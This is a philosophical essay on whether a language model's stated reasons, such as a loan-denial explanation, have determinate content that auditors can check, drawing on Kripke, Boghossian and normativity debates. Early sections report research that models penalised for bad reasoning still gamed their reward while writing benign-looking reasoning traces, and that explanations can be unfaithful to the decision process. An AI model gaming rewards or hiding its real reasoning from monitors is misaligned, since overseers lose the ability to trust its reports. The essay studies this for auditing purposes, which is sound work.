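# Whether a language model's stated reasons have determinate content that auditors can assess

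## What an auditor needs from a stated reason

A large language model that has scored an essay or turned down a loan can then give a reason for its decision. People have started to treat these *stated reasons* as evidence of how models work. An *auditor* is anyone outside the model who tests its statements against its behaviour, its internal states or the world. An auditor can check a stated reason only if it has a definite meaning. Whether it does is a question for the philosophy of language as much as for engineering, because philosophers developed their accounts of meaning with human speakers in mind.

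Suppose a lender uses a language model to screen loan applications. The model receives each applicant's file (bank statements, debts, work history, address) and returns a decision with a one-line explanation, which the lender forwards to the applicant. One applicant is a freelance translator whose monthly earnings vary widely, though she has had the same two clients for ten years. The model writes "Declined because income is unstable". She complains, and an auditor has to determine whether the stated reason is true.

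The translator's bank statements can help show whether her income is unstable, but they can't show whether unstable income is why the model declined her. Her income could be unstable even if the model declined her because of her postcode. Or the model could have misread a steady income as unstable, in which case the stated reason would be wrong about her income but still identify what led to the verdict. The difference matters to the translator because she'll contest a verdict about income by sending more payslips, which won't help if the problem was her postcode. The European consumer organisation BEUC makes the general point in *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that an explanation is worth having to the extent that the person can use it.

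Safety researchers already read models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, a practice that *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) describes as a key tool for oversight. In law, Article 86 of the EU AI Act, which the Commission reproduces on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page, entitles people whom certain high-risk AI decisions harm to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the organisation that used the system. Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, but under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) the rules that classify systems like the lender's as high-risk apply only from 2 December 2027, so the translator probably can't invoke it yet. (The duty falls on the lender, and nothing in the article makes the model's own line a sufficient explanation.)

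### How a model comes to write a reason

A language model is a long calculation containing billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers set the weights in two broad stages. In the first, they run the model over an enormous body of human writing. At each point, the model assigns a probability to every *token* (a word or piece of a word) that might come next, and training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token the human author actually wrote. In symbols, training lowers the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over all the text, where xₜ is the token at position t and p is the probability that the model gave it.

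A language model that predicts human writing well can continue "We declined the application because" much as a loan officer would, which means it can easily produce plausible reasons. People write "unstable income" about files with irregular earnings, so a model that has learned from their writing will tend to produce the phrase for such a file, whether or not the earnings affected its decision.

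The other stage is *reinforcement learning*, in which the model writes whole answers, each answer is scored, and training makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score may come from human raters, a second model that imitates them, or an automatic check. The lender, for instance, could run the model on old files and reward it whenever its verdict matched what the borrower later did. That reward would not correct the wording of the reason. If raters score the explanation instead, training favours explanations that raters like. Neither score compares the reason with the calculation that produced the verdict. Developers can also score the reasoning text itself, but according to *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Baker and colleagues found in 2025 that models penalised for bad reasoning still gamed their reward while writing reasoning that looked benign.

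Many current models write a long *reasoning trace*, or chain of thought, before they answer. A model produces its output one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next, so a trace that comes before the verdict can influence it. If the model explains its verdict afterwards, the explanation is further text that fits both the file and the verdict, and it can't have influenced the verdict. In the loan line, "Declined" comes before "because", so whatever settled the verdict did so before the model wrote about income.

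Both traces and later explanations can be true or false. People often report their reasons truthfully after the event, and a model can write a page of deliberation that makes no difference to its answer. In her doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), Sun treats step-by-step traces and free-text explanations as separate forms, and warns that explanations in general can be readable and persuasive while misaligned with the process behind the decision. Researchers call a stated reason *faithful* when it reports what produced the output.

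An auditor may see a summary or filtered version of the model's trace rather than the trace itself or a fresh explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) ranks the available material from closest to the model's calculation to furthest from it: the internal activity, the raw trace, a summary or filtered version of the trace, and the explanation on the user's screen. The translator's line is in the last category. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern models while they run, reports that Anthropic offers a setting that returns the raw trace, while OpenAI's reasoning models return only summaries, which OpenAI chose as a safety measure.

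### Four requirements

The auditor can reach an answer about the translator's line only if four conditions hold. The words must have determinate content, the sentence must be put forward as a claim, some fact in or about the model must determine whether that claim is true, and the auditor must be able to get evidence of that fact. People who argue about whether to trust a model's explanations often fail to separate these conditions, but any one of them can fail while the others hold.

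The *content* of a sentence, or of a mental state such as a belief, is how it represents things to be. Philosophers often describe content in terms of propositions. Chalmers (2025) sets out the standard picture in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, where a sentence expresses a proposition and is true if the proposition is. A *correctness condition* is what must be true for a use of a word to be correct, or for a sentence or belief to be true. For example, "unstable" applies correctly to an income on one reading if the amount varies a lot from month to month, and on another if the income is likely to stop.

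The *meaning-fixing facts* are the facts that make a word mean one thing and not another. Philosophers disagree about which facts these are. For a model's words, the possibilities include how people use the word, what role it plays inside the model, and which reading makes best sense of the model's overall behaviour. A *candidate interpretation* is an assignment of meanings that fits all the meaning-fixing facts, whatever they turn out to be. Content is *determinate* when there is only one candidate interpretation, or when all the candidates agree on the claim at issue.

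A word can be loose in general and still be clear enough in a particular sentence. Suppose a fruit picker's earnings vary and his contract ends in a month. His income is unstable whether the word means "variable" or "likely to stop", so an auditor doesn't need to know which was meant to agree that it is unstable. The translator's earnings vary but show no sign of stopping, so her income is unstable only in the first sense. Even with the fruit picker, auditors can agree about his income and disagree about the model's reason, since the model may have responded to the variation and ignored the end date.

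A stated reason could lack determinate content even when everything else the auditor needs is in place. Suppose the lender put its model through a long course of reinforcement learning and, as a result (this is contested), the meaning of "unstable" in the model's output no longer depends on the word's ordinary English use. In every file where the model has since written the word, the earnings both fluctuated and were due to end soon. The translator's file is the first in which they fluctuate but are not due to end soon. The auditor has complete access and establishes that the monthly fluctuations produced the verdict. The stated reason is true if "unstable" means fluctuating and false if it means due to end soon. If the facts that fix the word's meaning favour neither reading, nothing further the auditor could discover would settle whether the reason is true.

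A sentence can also have clear content without being a claim, since a person can suppose, quote or try out an idea without asserting it. Chalmers stresses this distinction for AI systems. The same proposition can figure in a belief, a goal or a supposition, and a system that believes lenders often refuse some demographic group is different from one that has this as a goal. Now suppose that the translator's line comes from the middle of a reasoning trace that reads, "Perhaps declined because income is unstable; no, the client history is solid; the problem is the existing debt." The words are clear and the auditor can find what caused the verdict, but an auditor who marks the line as a false report has misread a discarded hypothesis. Summaries make this error easier to make because, as Li and colleagues point out, a provider that condenses a trace may remove hedging, backtracking and self-correction.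 If the summary keeps the hypothesis and drops the "no", the auditor sees a flat assertion.

Then there has to be something for the claim to be true of. Li and colleagues offer one account of what that might be. On their definition, a step in a trace is mechanistically faithful when its content reflects the internal computation that produces the output, which requires that the model's internal activity encode the content and that this encoding contribute causally to the output. One could also look for the fact in the model's behaviour, for example in whether the verdict would have changed had the earnings been smoother. The auditor needn't first decide whether the model has a mind. Chalmers proposes "generalized" attitudes for exactly this purpose, and his simplest case is a thermostat, which plausibly represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70 without believing or wanting anything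 in the ordinary sense. (The definition from Li and colleagues does take for granted that the step has a content. If "unstable" has none that is determinate, it is unclear what the internal activity would have to encode.)

A model can state a reason for a decision it didn't make. Suppose the translator forgot to sign a page of her application, so the lender's software automatically rejects it. The software then passes her file to the model with an instruction to write the letter, and the model writes its usual sentence containing the word "unstable". That sentence doesn't explain any decision by the model, even if "unstable" is determinate, the lender presents the sentence as the model's reason, and the auditor can inspect every record.

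The most familiar problem for an auditor is a lack of evidence. Suppose that the model declined the applicant because her monthly earnings swung, and that it clearly stated this reason. The lender rents the model from a company that releases only summaries and has since retired that version, so nobody can rerun the file with smoother earnings to see what changes. The auditor therefore can't show that the stated reason is true, even though it is.

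More access would help there, but access and evidence aren't the same thing. Li and colleagues had models analyse computer code for security holes, then asked a jury of three other language models to grade the analyses. The jurors saw the code, the trace, the final answer and even a reference answer. On 59 test cases for one of the models, the jury picked the exact grade 42% of the time, when giving every case the commonest grade would have scored 53%. A human expert with the same materials did better. On a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, the expert's match with the original human grades came to 0.56 and the jury's to about 0.15. So "the evidence is available" is always short for available to a particular kind of auditor. (The jury was grading whether the analyses were right about the code, which is a simpler matter than whether they were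 true of the model.)

### Three verdicts that look alike

If the auditor fails to confirm the translator's stated reason, the reason may be false, it may be impossible to find out whether it is true, or there may be nothing definite for it to describe. One way to tell these cases apart is to ask whether another sentence of the same form would have been true.

If a model's stated reason is false, another reason is typically true. For example, the model may have declined the translator because of her debts, in which case it should have said so. The auditor can put the true reason in the letter, and the translator can contest it. If nobody can find out whether the stated reason is true, there may still be a true reason, possibly the one the model gave, but the auditor can't identify it. The auditor then needs better access or better methods, and until those are available should report the stated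 reason as unverified.

When there is nothing definite for the reason to be true of, better access won't help, and the remedy depends on the cause. If the problem is the word "unstable", the auditor can drop it and write that monthly swings moved the verdict, which is clear and true. If the model never decided anything, the letter can't include any reason of the model's, however it is worded. Some people would call the line about the unsigned application simply false. The philosophers Bertrand Russell and P. F. Strawson disagreed in this way about "The present king of France is bald", which Russell counted as false because there is no such king and Strawson thought was neither true nor false. The auditor doesn't need to settle that dispute, because the lender has to do the same thing about the letter either way.

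In practice, it is hard to tell "nobody can find out" from "there is nothing there", because a search finds nothing in either case. In a second study, Li and colleagues added hints that appealed to an authority to factual questions and found cases where the hints changed models' answers. They then ran seven analyses of the models' internal activity to look for a compact mechanism behind the change, and none isolated one. They decline to conclude that no such mechanism exists or that the models' traces were unfaithful. That seems right, because the computation might be spread too widely for those methods to detect. Similarly, an auditor who searched the lender's model for a state that tracks unstable income and found none could not conclude that no such state exists.

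Confusing "false" with "indeterminate" causes a different problem. An auditor who notices only one reading of "unstable" may report that the reason is false when the facts about meaning don't support that finding. The lender, by contrast, is tempted to use the ambiguity to avoid ever admitting that the model gave a wrong reason. Since nothing settles which reading is right, it can defend the translator's letter by saying that her earnings vary, and the next applicant's by saying that his contract is ending.

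## Correctness conditions and the claim that content is normative

An auditor who wants to stop the lender from switching between readings will insist that the model ought to keep to one sense of "unstable". Some philosophers go further and hold *normativism*, the view that nothing has meaning or content unless some norm, an "ought" or a "may", is in force. If they are right, and if a language model isn't the sort of thing that ought to do anything, then the line in the translator's letter may have no content for the auditor to check.

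The current debate goes back to a remark in Saul Kripke's 1982 sceptical argument about whether any fact makes a word mean one thing and not another. Suppose a woman means addition by "+". Kripke wrote that this implies she should answer 125 when asked for 68 + 57, but not that she will, since she might make a mistake.

### The simple argument

The best-known argument for normativism starts from a premise that nobody disputes. Boghossian (1989), in *The Rule-Following Considerations*, noted that if the word "green" means green, it applies correctly to green things and to nothing else. He took this to imply "normative truths" about a speaker's behaviour with the word. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normativity of Meaning and Content* (2009), the reasoning goes by the name of "the simple argument" and has a single step:

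- If "green" means green for a speaker, it is correct for her to apply "green" to a thing if and only if the thing is green.
- Therefore, if "green" means green for a speaker, she ought to apply "green" to a thing if and only if the thing is green.

Applying a word, in this sense, means asserting it of something, so asking "Is that green?" doesn't count. The premise just gives the word's correctness condition, and a word without one would hardly have a meaning. Verheggen (2011), in *Semantic Normativity and Naturalism*, calls this the trivial sense in which meaning is normative. The conclusion replaces the premise's "it is correct for her" with "she ought", so the argument works only if calling a use correct already implies that the speaker ought to make it.

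Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss, Anandi Hattiangadi, Jerry Fodor and Paul Horwich all accept that words have correctness conditions but deny that this makes meaning normative. On their view, "correct" may only classify uses of "green" as true or false. Someone who calls a red apple green has said something false, but whether she has done something she ought not to have done depends on other matters, such as whether her listener was relying on her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Normativity of Meaning and Content*, any classification, even sorting objects into chairs and non-chairs, can lead to an "ought" when combined with a suitable norm. If people ought to speak the truth, they ought to call only green things green, but that "ought" comes from the norm about truth and not from the meaning of "green".

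Boghossian himself came to accept much of this. In *Is Meaning Normative?*, he argues that a person who means addition by "+" and wants to mislead her questioner should give some answer other than 125. What she means implies only that she should say 125 *if* she wants to tell the truth. Any fact can produce an "ought" that depends on what one wants. If it's raining and you don't want to get wet, you should take an umbrella, but that doesn't make rain normative. Similarly, a lender that wanted to hide discrimination by postcode could give "income is unstable" as its reason, and this would work only because the sentence kept its usual meaning.

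One normativist reply, from Allan Gibbard and Daniel Whiting, is that the concept of correctness is itself normative. Whiting adds that people ordinarily use the word "correct" that way. Glüer and Wikforss answered the point about usage by citing Merriam-Webster, which lists both "true or accurate" and "proper or appropriate" as senses of "correct", so we can't tell from the word alone which sense belongs in the premise.

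Whiting and others find better support in a distinction that Gideon Rosen drew. When a pianist plays the Moonlight Sonata correctly, the performance is correct because the pianist plays the right notes. Calling it correct adds the further claim that it has whatever feature makes performances of that piece correct. Similarly, the fact that "green" is true of a leaf could be non-normative, while the claim that it is correct to call the leaf green is normative. This shows that there could be a normative notion of correctness for words, but not that a theory of meaning needs one. Exactly the same uses of "unstable" would be correct on the normative and non-normative notions, and an auditor comparing the lender's letters with its files only has to know which uses those are.

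On lying, Whiting argues that the obligation to use words correctly is real but weak, so other considerations can outweigh it, as they can outweigh a promise. Hattiangadi objects that a genuine obligation, however weak, doesn't lapse just because someone doesn't feel like meeting it. If neither the speaker nor her audience cares whether what she says is true, it's hard to see what obligation remains. Whiting thinks one does, and that the speaker violates it, though not seriously. The two sides seem to have different intuitions about "correct", and the simple argument can't show which is right because one of them is among its premises.

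Boghossian takes an intermediate position in *The Normativity of Meaning Revisited*, treating correctness as evaluative but not prescriptive. Once people adopt a standard for using a word, playing a score or folding a folding bicycle, they can judge later performances correct or incorrect by it, though nobody has to fold the bicycle. If normativity is no more than this, a model's words could easily have it, since an output can fall short of a standard even if the model had no duty to meet it.

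### What the "ought" would require

Even if "correct" implies an "ought", it is difficult to say what the speaker ought to do. Suppose a loan officer uses "unstable" to mean fluctuating. According to the simple argument, he ought to apply the word to an income if and only if the income fluctuates. But he could never apply it to every fluctuating income, and most philosophers accept that a person ought to do something only if he can do it.

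Normativists have tried to fix this by changing the scope of the "ought". On a narrow reading, if "unstable" means fluctuating for him, he ought to call an income unstable whenever it fluctuates. This gives him a definite instruction for each fluctuating income, but there are too many for him to carry out. On an intermediate reading, if "unstable" means fluctuating for him, he ought to ensure, for each income, that he calls it unstable if and only if it fluctuates. This obligation holds whether or not a given income fluctuates, but there are still too many incomes for him to meet it in every case.

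On a wide reading, the "ought" applies to the whole conditional, including what the word means. The loan officer ought to ensure that, if he means fluctuating by "unstable", he calls an income unstable if and only if it fluctuates. He can do this because he can stop using the word with that meaning. But then someone who has called a steady income unstable can comply by changing what he means, which doesn't help an auditor whose complaint was that the lender kept changing what the word meant.

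Another repair weakens "if and only if" to "only if", so that the loan officer ought to call an income unstable only if it fluctuates. He no longer has to comment on every income, but Krister Bykvist and Hattiangadi point out that he may no longer have to do anything. If an income is steady, it follows that he has no obligation to call it unstable, but not that he ought *not* to. He could therefore call every steady income unstable without breaking the norm.

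One can repair the norm by letting the "ought" govern the whole conditional, so that the loan officer must see to it that he calls an income unstable only if it fluctuates. This forbids the false use, and he can comply by keeping quiet. García-Carpintero, in *Constitutive vs. Normative Accounts of Speech and Mental Acts*, writes the proposed norms of assertion in this form. But its use there also shows a drawback, because the repaired norm looks like a rule about asserting things, which would apply whatever "unstable" meant.

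Whiting's preferred repair replaces "ought" with "may", so that the loan officer may call an income unstable if and only if it fluctuates. Permission to do something doesn't require the ability to do it, so the number of incomes is no longer a problem. And since he may *not* call a steady income unstable, false uses are violations. This seems the best of these formulations, but it still depends on treating a true use as a permitted one, which Glüer and Wikforss refused to do. It also never requires anyone to say anything true, so a lender that gave no reasons would comply.

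### The argument from belief

People can lie with words that keep their meaning, so assertion is a poor place to look for an "ought" that comes from meaning alone. Belief is more promising. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Aim of Belief*, there is nothing defective about imagining that snow is black, but there is something wrong with believing it. Boghossian (2003), in *The Normativity of Content*, built an argument on that difference. (It is about believers in general, and whether models have beliefs is a separate matter.)

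A belief that p is correct if and only if p. Boghossian's example, which he takes from Gibbard, is the belief that George Mallory reached the summit of Everest on his last climb. If "correct" implies "ought" here, there are two norms to consider:

- One ought to believe that Mallory reached the summit only if he did.
- If Mallory reached the summit, one ought to believe that he did.

Boghossian accepts the norm against believing falsehoods. He rejects the demand to believe that Mallory reached the summit if he did, because the general version would require people to believe every truth. The norm he keeps is objective, meaning that it depends on the facts and not on anyone's evidence. If all the evidence suggests that Mallory reached the summit but he didn't, a historian can be reasonable in believing that he did and still believe what she ought not to. The norm also doesn't depend on what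 she wants. Boghossian thinks that being subject to it is part of what makes a state a belief, so nobody understands "Ebenezer believes that Mallory reached the summit" without understanding that Ebenezer ought to believe this only if it's true.

That would make belief normative, but not yet content, because other states have content too. Ebenezer can want it to snow, or merely entertain the thought that it will, and no "ought" seems to apply to him just because those states have content. To get from belief to content, Boghossian proposes that people understand what content is only through understanding belief. He argues that to want something is to want things to be other than one takes them to be, or at least to be unsure how they are, so nobody could grasp the idea of desire without the idea of belief. The idea of belief doesn't depend on the idea of desire, since one can imagine a creature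 that has views about the world but no wishes about it. If every other state with content depended on belief in this one-sided way, the norm on belief would be part of the concept of content. Boghossian couldn't establish the dependence for merely entertaining a thought, and he left the question unresolved.

There are objections at each stage. Opponents of the simple argument say again that "correct" may only mean "true". A belief's content is true or false, and people generally want true beliefs because these help them get what they are after. Those two facts could fully explain the feeling that something has gone wrong with a false belief. The "only if" norm has the same weakness as before. If Mallory failed, it follows that nobody is required to believe he succeeded, but not that anyone is required not to believe it. Replacing "ought" with "may" fixes this, though critics reply that a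 permission is too weak to explain why people ought to follow their evidence. According to Fassio's *Belief, Correctness and Normativity* (2011), Bykvist and Hattiangadi concluded from these problems that no claim about what one ought to believe can capture the correctness of belief.

Glüer and Wikforss also argue that nobody could use the norm. To apply it, the historian would first have to decide whether Mallory reached the summit, and by then she would already have the belief. Boghossian gives a fair reply, which compares the norm to the investor's rule of buying low and selling high. No one can follow that rule directly, so investors follow other rules, such as rules about earnings or price charts, as a means to it. In the same way, people follow rules about evidence as a means to believing the truth. This explains how an objective norm could matter to someone, but people are still guided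 only by the rules about evidence.

The step from belief to content has the least support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence from developmental psychology that children acquire the concept of desire before that of belief, and Alexander Miller has argued that the two concepts depend on each other. Kalantari (2015) responds that content would be normative even if they depended on each other. But understanding what it is to have an attitude toward a thought seems different from understanding what a thought is. Boghossian's later view is that these norms come from belief, since the same content can occur in hopes and desires, which have different norms, if any. The hypothesis the model discarded in its trace, for example, had content, and there was nothing wrong with writing it down.

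Even if the argument succeeded, it would show only that an auditor can't understand the concept of content without understanding certain norms. That leaves open whether a model's states must be subject to a norm in order to *have* content. Gibbard, who defends the normativity of meaning, holds that the concept of meaning is normative while the property of meaning is natural.

### Norms that follow from content and norms that create it

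"Meaning is normative" can express two different claims. Speaks (2009) distinguishes them by asking whether normativity is something a theory of meaning has to explain or something it uses to explain meaning. Liebesman, in *The Normativity of Meaning*, distinguishes them by asking whether facts about what people ought to do hold in virtue of facts about meaning, or the other way around.

Some norms follow from something already in place. Once I have promised to come to dinner, for example, I ought to come. Other norms create the thing they govern. Without the rules of chess nobody could castle, although people could still push a king and a rook around a board. Boghossian argued for norms that follow from meaning. Wittgenstein, in writings from the middle of his career, held that rules create meaning, and thought that a word without rules for its use has no meaning yet. Robert Brandom also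 holds that norms create meaning, and takes those norms to be implicit in a community's practice.

Roughly, an auditor need only worry about norms that create content, because a model under no such norms would have no content to check. If norms merely follow from content, the auditor can still check the model's stated reasons even if normativism is false, since truth conditions are enough for checking. Both points need some qualification.

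If norms merely follow from a word's meaning, then other facts make "unstable" mean fluctuating. The word would still mean fluctuating even if no "ought" followed, and the auditor could still compare the sentence with the facts.

The case is harder if this sort of normativism is true and models are exempt from norms. Normativists of both kinds think there is no meaning without a norm, so the model's words would have no meaning, even though norms do nothing to produce meaning. But the auditor can reason in the other direction, from meaning to norms. Suppose the lender's model has written "unstable" in a hundred thousand files, nearly always where earnings swing from month to month, and stops writing it when somebody smooths the figures. If facts like these are enough to fix a meaning, the word has one. Then either the model is under a norm after all or norms don't always follow from content,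 and the auditor can accept either conclusion.

The auditor needs error to be possible. If "unstable" meant whatever the model applied it to, the model could never misapply it, and a statement about the translator's income couldn't be false. Kripke's readers call this the problem of error. It has little to do with normativity, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, but the two are easy to confuse because both involve talk of getting things wrong. An account of meaning has to make it possible for a speaker to apply a word to something it isn't true of, but it can do so without any claim about what she ought to say.

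If norms create content, then the stated reasons of a model under no norms have no content for auditors to check. But it is hard to establish that a model is under no norms, because normativists disagree about what it takes for a rule to be in force. Some require the speaker to follow the rule, meaning that she tries to do what it demands. Others require only that she accept it. An ice hockey player who deliberately spears an opponent isn't following the rule against spearing, but he accepted the rule by joining the game, and the referee can penalise him. A third group compares the rules of language to the laws of a state, which apply to citizens whether or not they accept them.

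A model that can't try to do anything or accept anything would fail the requirements of the first two groups, but it might still meet those of the third. The letter to the translator is in English, and one could hold that the rules for the English word "unstable" apply to whatever appears in such a letter. There may even be an "ought" for things that aren't agents and don't try to do anything. Benjamin Jarvis suggests that a map ought to represent the terrain correctly, because that is what a map is for, and he thinks beliefs are like this too.

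### The regress

The idea that speakers create meaning by following rules faces a serious regress problem. A person seemingly needs some grasp of what a rule requires in order to follow it, and not just behave in a way that happens to fit it. A loan officer who follows the rule "write 'unstable' only about incomes that fluctuate" must have an intention, or something like one, with that content. If content exists only where someone follows a rule, he must follow a second rule for that intention to have content, which requires a second intention, and so on without end. Swindlehurst reports a version of this argument by Glüer and Wikforss, who conclude that not all belief formation can be guided by norms.

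W. V. Quine saw a form of the problem in the 1930s. Speakers can't have set up the rules of their first language by explicit agreement, since they would have needed a language to agree in. If the rules are instead implicit in what speakers do, it's unclear what talk of rules adds to a description of their habits. So the normativist has to choose between a regress and a notion of a rule that adds nothing, although according to *Rules Regresses* the situation is slightly more complicated.

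Some philosophers read Wittgenstein as offering a way out, which is that the most basic kind of rule-following is blind and involves no prior intention. On Miller's less drastic version, a speaker accepts the rule, and her acceptance causes her to use the word as she does, but she doesn't *infer* what to do from it. This helps with the form of the regress in which applying a rule always requires an inference and each inference requires another rule, but it doesn't explain how her acceptance came to have content.

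The cleaner response to the regress is to give up the claim that speakers must be guided by the rules and say that the rules are in force regardless of anyone's attitudes towards them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the norm-based account of mental content may be viable only in this form. The regress threatens the versions of normativism that demand the most from a speaker (trying, accepting, intending), which are also the versions that would most clearly exclude a language model. The version that avoids the regress demands nothing from the speaker, so a model's lack of intentions wouldn't be enough to disqualify the model. That version would still have to explain what puts a rule in force for one thing and not another.

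Hannah Ginsborg's account is an exception, and probably the one that someone who doubts that models mean anything should prefer. She thinks a word has a particular meaning for a speaker if the speaker is disposed to use it in a certain way and to regard those uses as appropriate. On her account, this attitude requires no earlier grasp of a rule or a meaning, so the regress doesn't start, and it separates a speaker from a parrot or an automaton. A model that used "unstable" flawlessly but didn't regard any of its uses as appropriate would therefore mean nothing by the word. Miller objects that it makes little sense to regard a use as appropriate unless one already takes the word to have a meaning or to be subject to some standard. If he is right, Ginsborg has assumed part of what she set out to explain. An auditor would also struggle to apply her test, because a model can easily write that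 it chose the right word, but the content of that sentence would be in question too.

### What a norm would add for the auditor

Suppose the auditor has shown that the translator's postcode led to the verdict, so the stated reason is false. If there is also a norm against giving false reasons, whoever gave this one is at fault, but the norm didn't help the auditor find that the reason was false.

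García-Carpintero explains well where the complaint comes from. A content by itself only divides the ways things could be into those that fit it and those that don't. A mismatch with how things are is enough to make an assertion incorrect, but not an order or an invitation to imagine something. So the fault depends on the kind of act as well as on the content. He holds that norms define assertion, much as rules define a game.

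Philosophers disagree about which norm governs assertion. Timothy Williamson proposes that one must assert only what one knows. Others propose that one must assert only what is true, or only what it is reasonable for one to believe. These norms give different results for the lender's letters. Suppose that unstable income really was the model's reason, but the model produced the sentence only because training had rewarded explanations that sound like it. The sentence satisfies the truth norm, but it plausibly breaks the knowledge norm because the model was right by luck. Or suppose that the lender copied a false reason from a log it had good grounds to trust. The lender has broken the truth and knowledge norms, but not the norm of reasonable belief. If an auditor reports only that a reason is "incorrect", the translator can't tell whether anyone did anything wrong.

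The lender can be the speaker at fault, because it sent the letter and can have duties to the people it writes to whether or not the model has any. Those duties come from law, contracts or ordinary morality, and none of them has to follow from the meaning of "unstable". If the lender defended itself by arguing that models can't be subject to norms, that might excuse the model, but the lender would still be responsible for a false letter.

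García-Carpintero compares disputes about assertion to a card game whose players all say they are playing rummy but disagree about how many combinations a player may lay down in one turn. Their play so far fits two possible games, and there may be no fact about which one they are playing. The lender can avoid this sort of dispute by promising in writing that the reasons in its letters are true, so that it would be at fault whenever one was false. But the promise wouldn't settle whether "unstable" means fluctuating or likely to stop, so nobody could tell from it which letters broke it.

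## Whether past use can fix one meaning

Kripke's sceptical argument attacks the obvious way to find out what "unstable" means in the lender's letters, which is to look at how the model has used the word so far. The remark about what a speaker *should* answer comes from the same argument. Kripke presented it as Wittgenstein's argument as it had struck him, and had an imaginary sceptic make it.

### Plus and quus

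Suppose the woman who means addition by "+" has never added a number as large as 57. (Everyone has some limit of this kind, since there are infinitely many numbers and a person adds only finitely many of them.) Someone asks her for 68 + 57. She answers 125, checks her working and gets 125 again. The sceptic tells her she should have said 5. He agrees that 68 and 57 add up to 125, but he claims that she has never used "+" for addition. She has used it for another function, "quus":

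- x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
- x quus y = 5, otherwise

Since 68 isn't less than 57, 68 quus 57 is 5. If she wants to go on using "+" as she always has, 5 is the right answer.

Kripke grants that this is a wild hypothesis. But if it's false, some fact about the woman must make it false, and her past answers don't, because plus and quus agree on every sum she has ever done. She might say that she learned to add by counting out two heaps of marbles, pushing them together and counting the result. But all her heaps have been small too, and perhaps by "count" she meant "quount", which is counting except when one of the joined heaps has 57 or more marbles, when the answer is 5. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* describes the resulting regress, in which every rule she cites to interpret an earlier rule needs interpreting itself.

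The sceptic allows her a perfect memory and full access to everything she has ever done or thought. If someone who could see all the facts would still find none that picks out plus, then there is no such fact, and the problem isn't just that she can't find out what she meant. The same reasoning applies to what she means now, and to every other word. Kripke called the conclusion that nobody means anything "insane and intolerable" and didn't accept it.

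Suppose every file the lender's model has received so far contained fewer than 57 months of bank statements, and the model has written "unstable" about the incomes that fluctuated. The translator then sends ten years of statements. Call an income *quunstable* if it fluctuates and the file covers fewer than 57 months, or if it is likely to stop and the file covers 57 months or more. All the model's past uses of "unstable" fit both meanings. Her income fluctuates but shows no sign of stopping, so it is unstable but not quunstable, and the auditor can't tell from the past files which meaning "unstable" has in the model's line about her.

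This problem is worse than ordinary uncertainty over whether "unstable" means fluctuating or likely to stop. An auditor can reduce that uncertainty by finding files where only one of the two meanings applies. But however many files she collects, some quus-like meaning will fit all of them and differ from the ordinary meaning on the next one.

### What the speaker would do

The most popular reply is that meaning depends on what a speaker is disposed to do as well as on what she has done. The woman would have said 125 all along if anyone had asked. A model's dispositions are unusually easy to study, because an auditor can invent files and run the model on them. If the model writes "unstable" about fluctuating incomes in long files, and doesn't write it about steady incomes that are due to end, then it isn't disposed to use the word for quunstable incomes.

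Kripke's sceptic answers that dispositions are finite too. Nobody is disposed to add two numbers that would take longer than a lifetime to read, so the woman's dispositions fit both addition and "skaddition", which matches addition for numbers she could handle and gives 5 for the rest. Simon Blackburn replied that a glass is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri, even though it would decay before anyone could get it there. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), Boghossian thinks the comparison fails because the glass could stay the same on Alpha Centauri, whereas a person who could add such numbers might need a brain the size of the universe, and what she would do with that brain is no evidence of her dispositions now.

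I doubt that an auditor needs to care who wins this exchange.

Skaddition and addition give different answers only for sums that nobody will ever do, and content is determinate when the candidate meanings agree on the claim at issue. No applicant will send a file too long for anyone to read. A model can also take in only a limited amount of text, so it could only ever receive finitely many files, and its weights determine how likely it is to write "unstable" about each.

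The problem of error is more serious. Suppose a man never carries when he adds, so he answers 28 when asked for 19 + 19. We want to say that he means addition and gets it wrong. But if his dispositions fix what he means, he means some other function, for which 28 is right. Now suppose the lender's model calls every salary paid in a foreign currency "unstable", however steady it is. The auditor wants to report that those letters are false, but on the simple dispositional account they are true, because "unstable" means "fluctuating or paid in a foreign currency".

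Jared Warren has tried to repair the account by counting only what a speaker is stably disposed to answer in normal situations, when she isn't drunk, exhausted or drugged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that she could still mean some quus-like function and be answering wrongly in all those situations, unless "normal" already implies that she means addition. The repair has a simpler problem with the model, which makes the same mistake on foreign salaries every time, although the files are legible and the hardware works. Excluding abnormal conditions therefore doesn't remove the mistake.

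### Natural meanings, a sense of fit, and other people

Quus may be too contrived to be what anyone means. The philosopher David Lewis argued that the best interpretation of a speaker gives her words the most natural meanings that fit her use. He called quaddition "worse by a disjunction" because it requires doing one thing with small numbers and another with large ones. Critics reply that naturalness was devised for properties like mass, and it's unclear how it applies to mathematical functions. They also point out that the woman knows what she means by "+" without inferring it from facts about naturalness.

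That last objection has little force for auditors, who have to infer what a model means anyway. Naturalness gives them a decent reason to ignore quunstability. But the choice they actually face is between "fluctuating" and "likely to stop", and naturalness doesn't help there because both are natural meanings.

Lewis, Ghani and colleagues (2025) try to make the idea of a natural continuation exact in *Filter Equivariant Functions*, which studies functions that turn one list into another. They require that removing chosen items before applying the function give the same result as removing them afterwards, and that the same hold for relabelling items. If a function meets both requirements, a single example on a two-item list, such as turning [2, 3] into [3, 2], fixes what it does to lists of every length. The result applies only to functions with these symmetries, and Lewis and colleagues concede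 that a sceptic could ask the same question about the symmetries.

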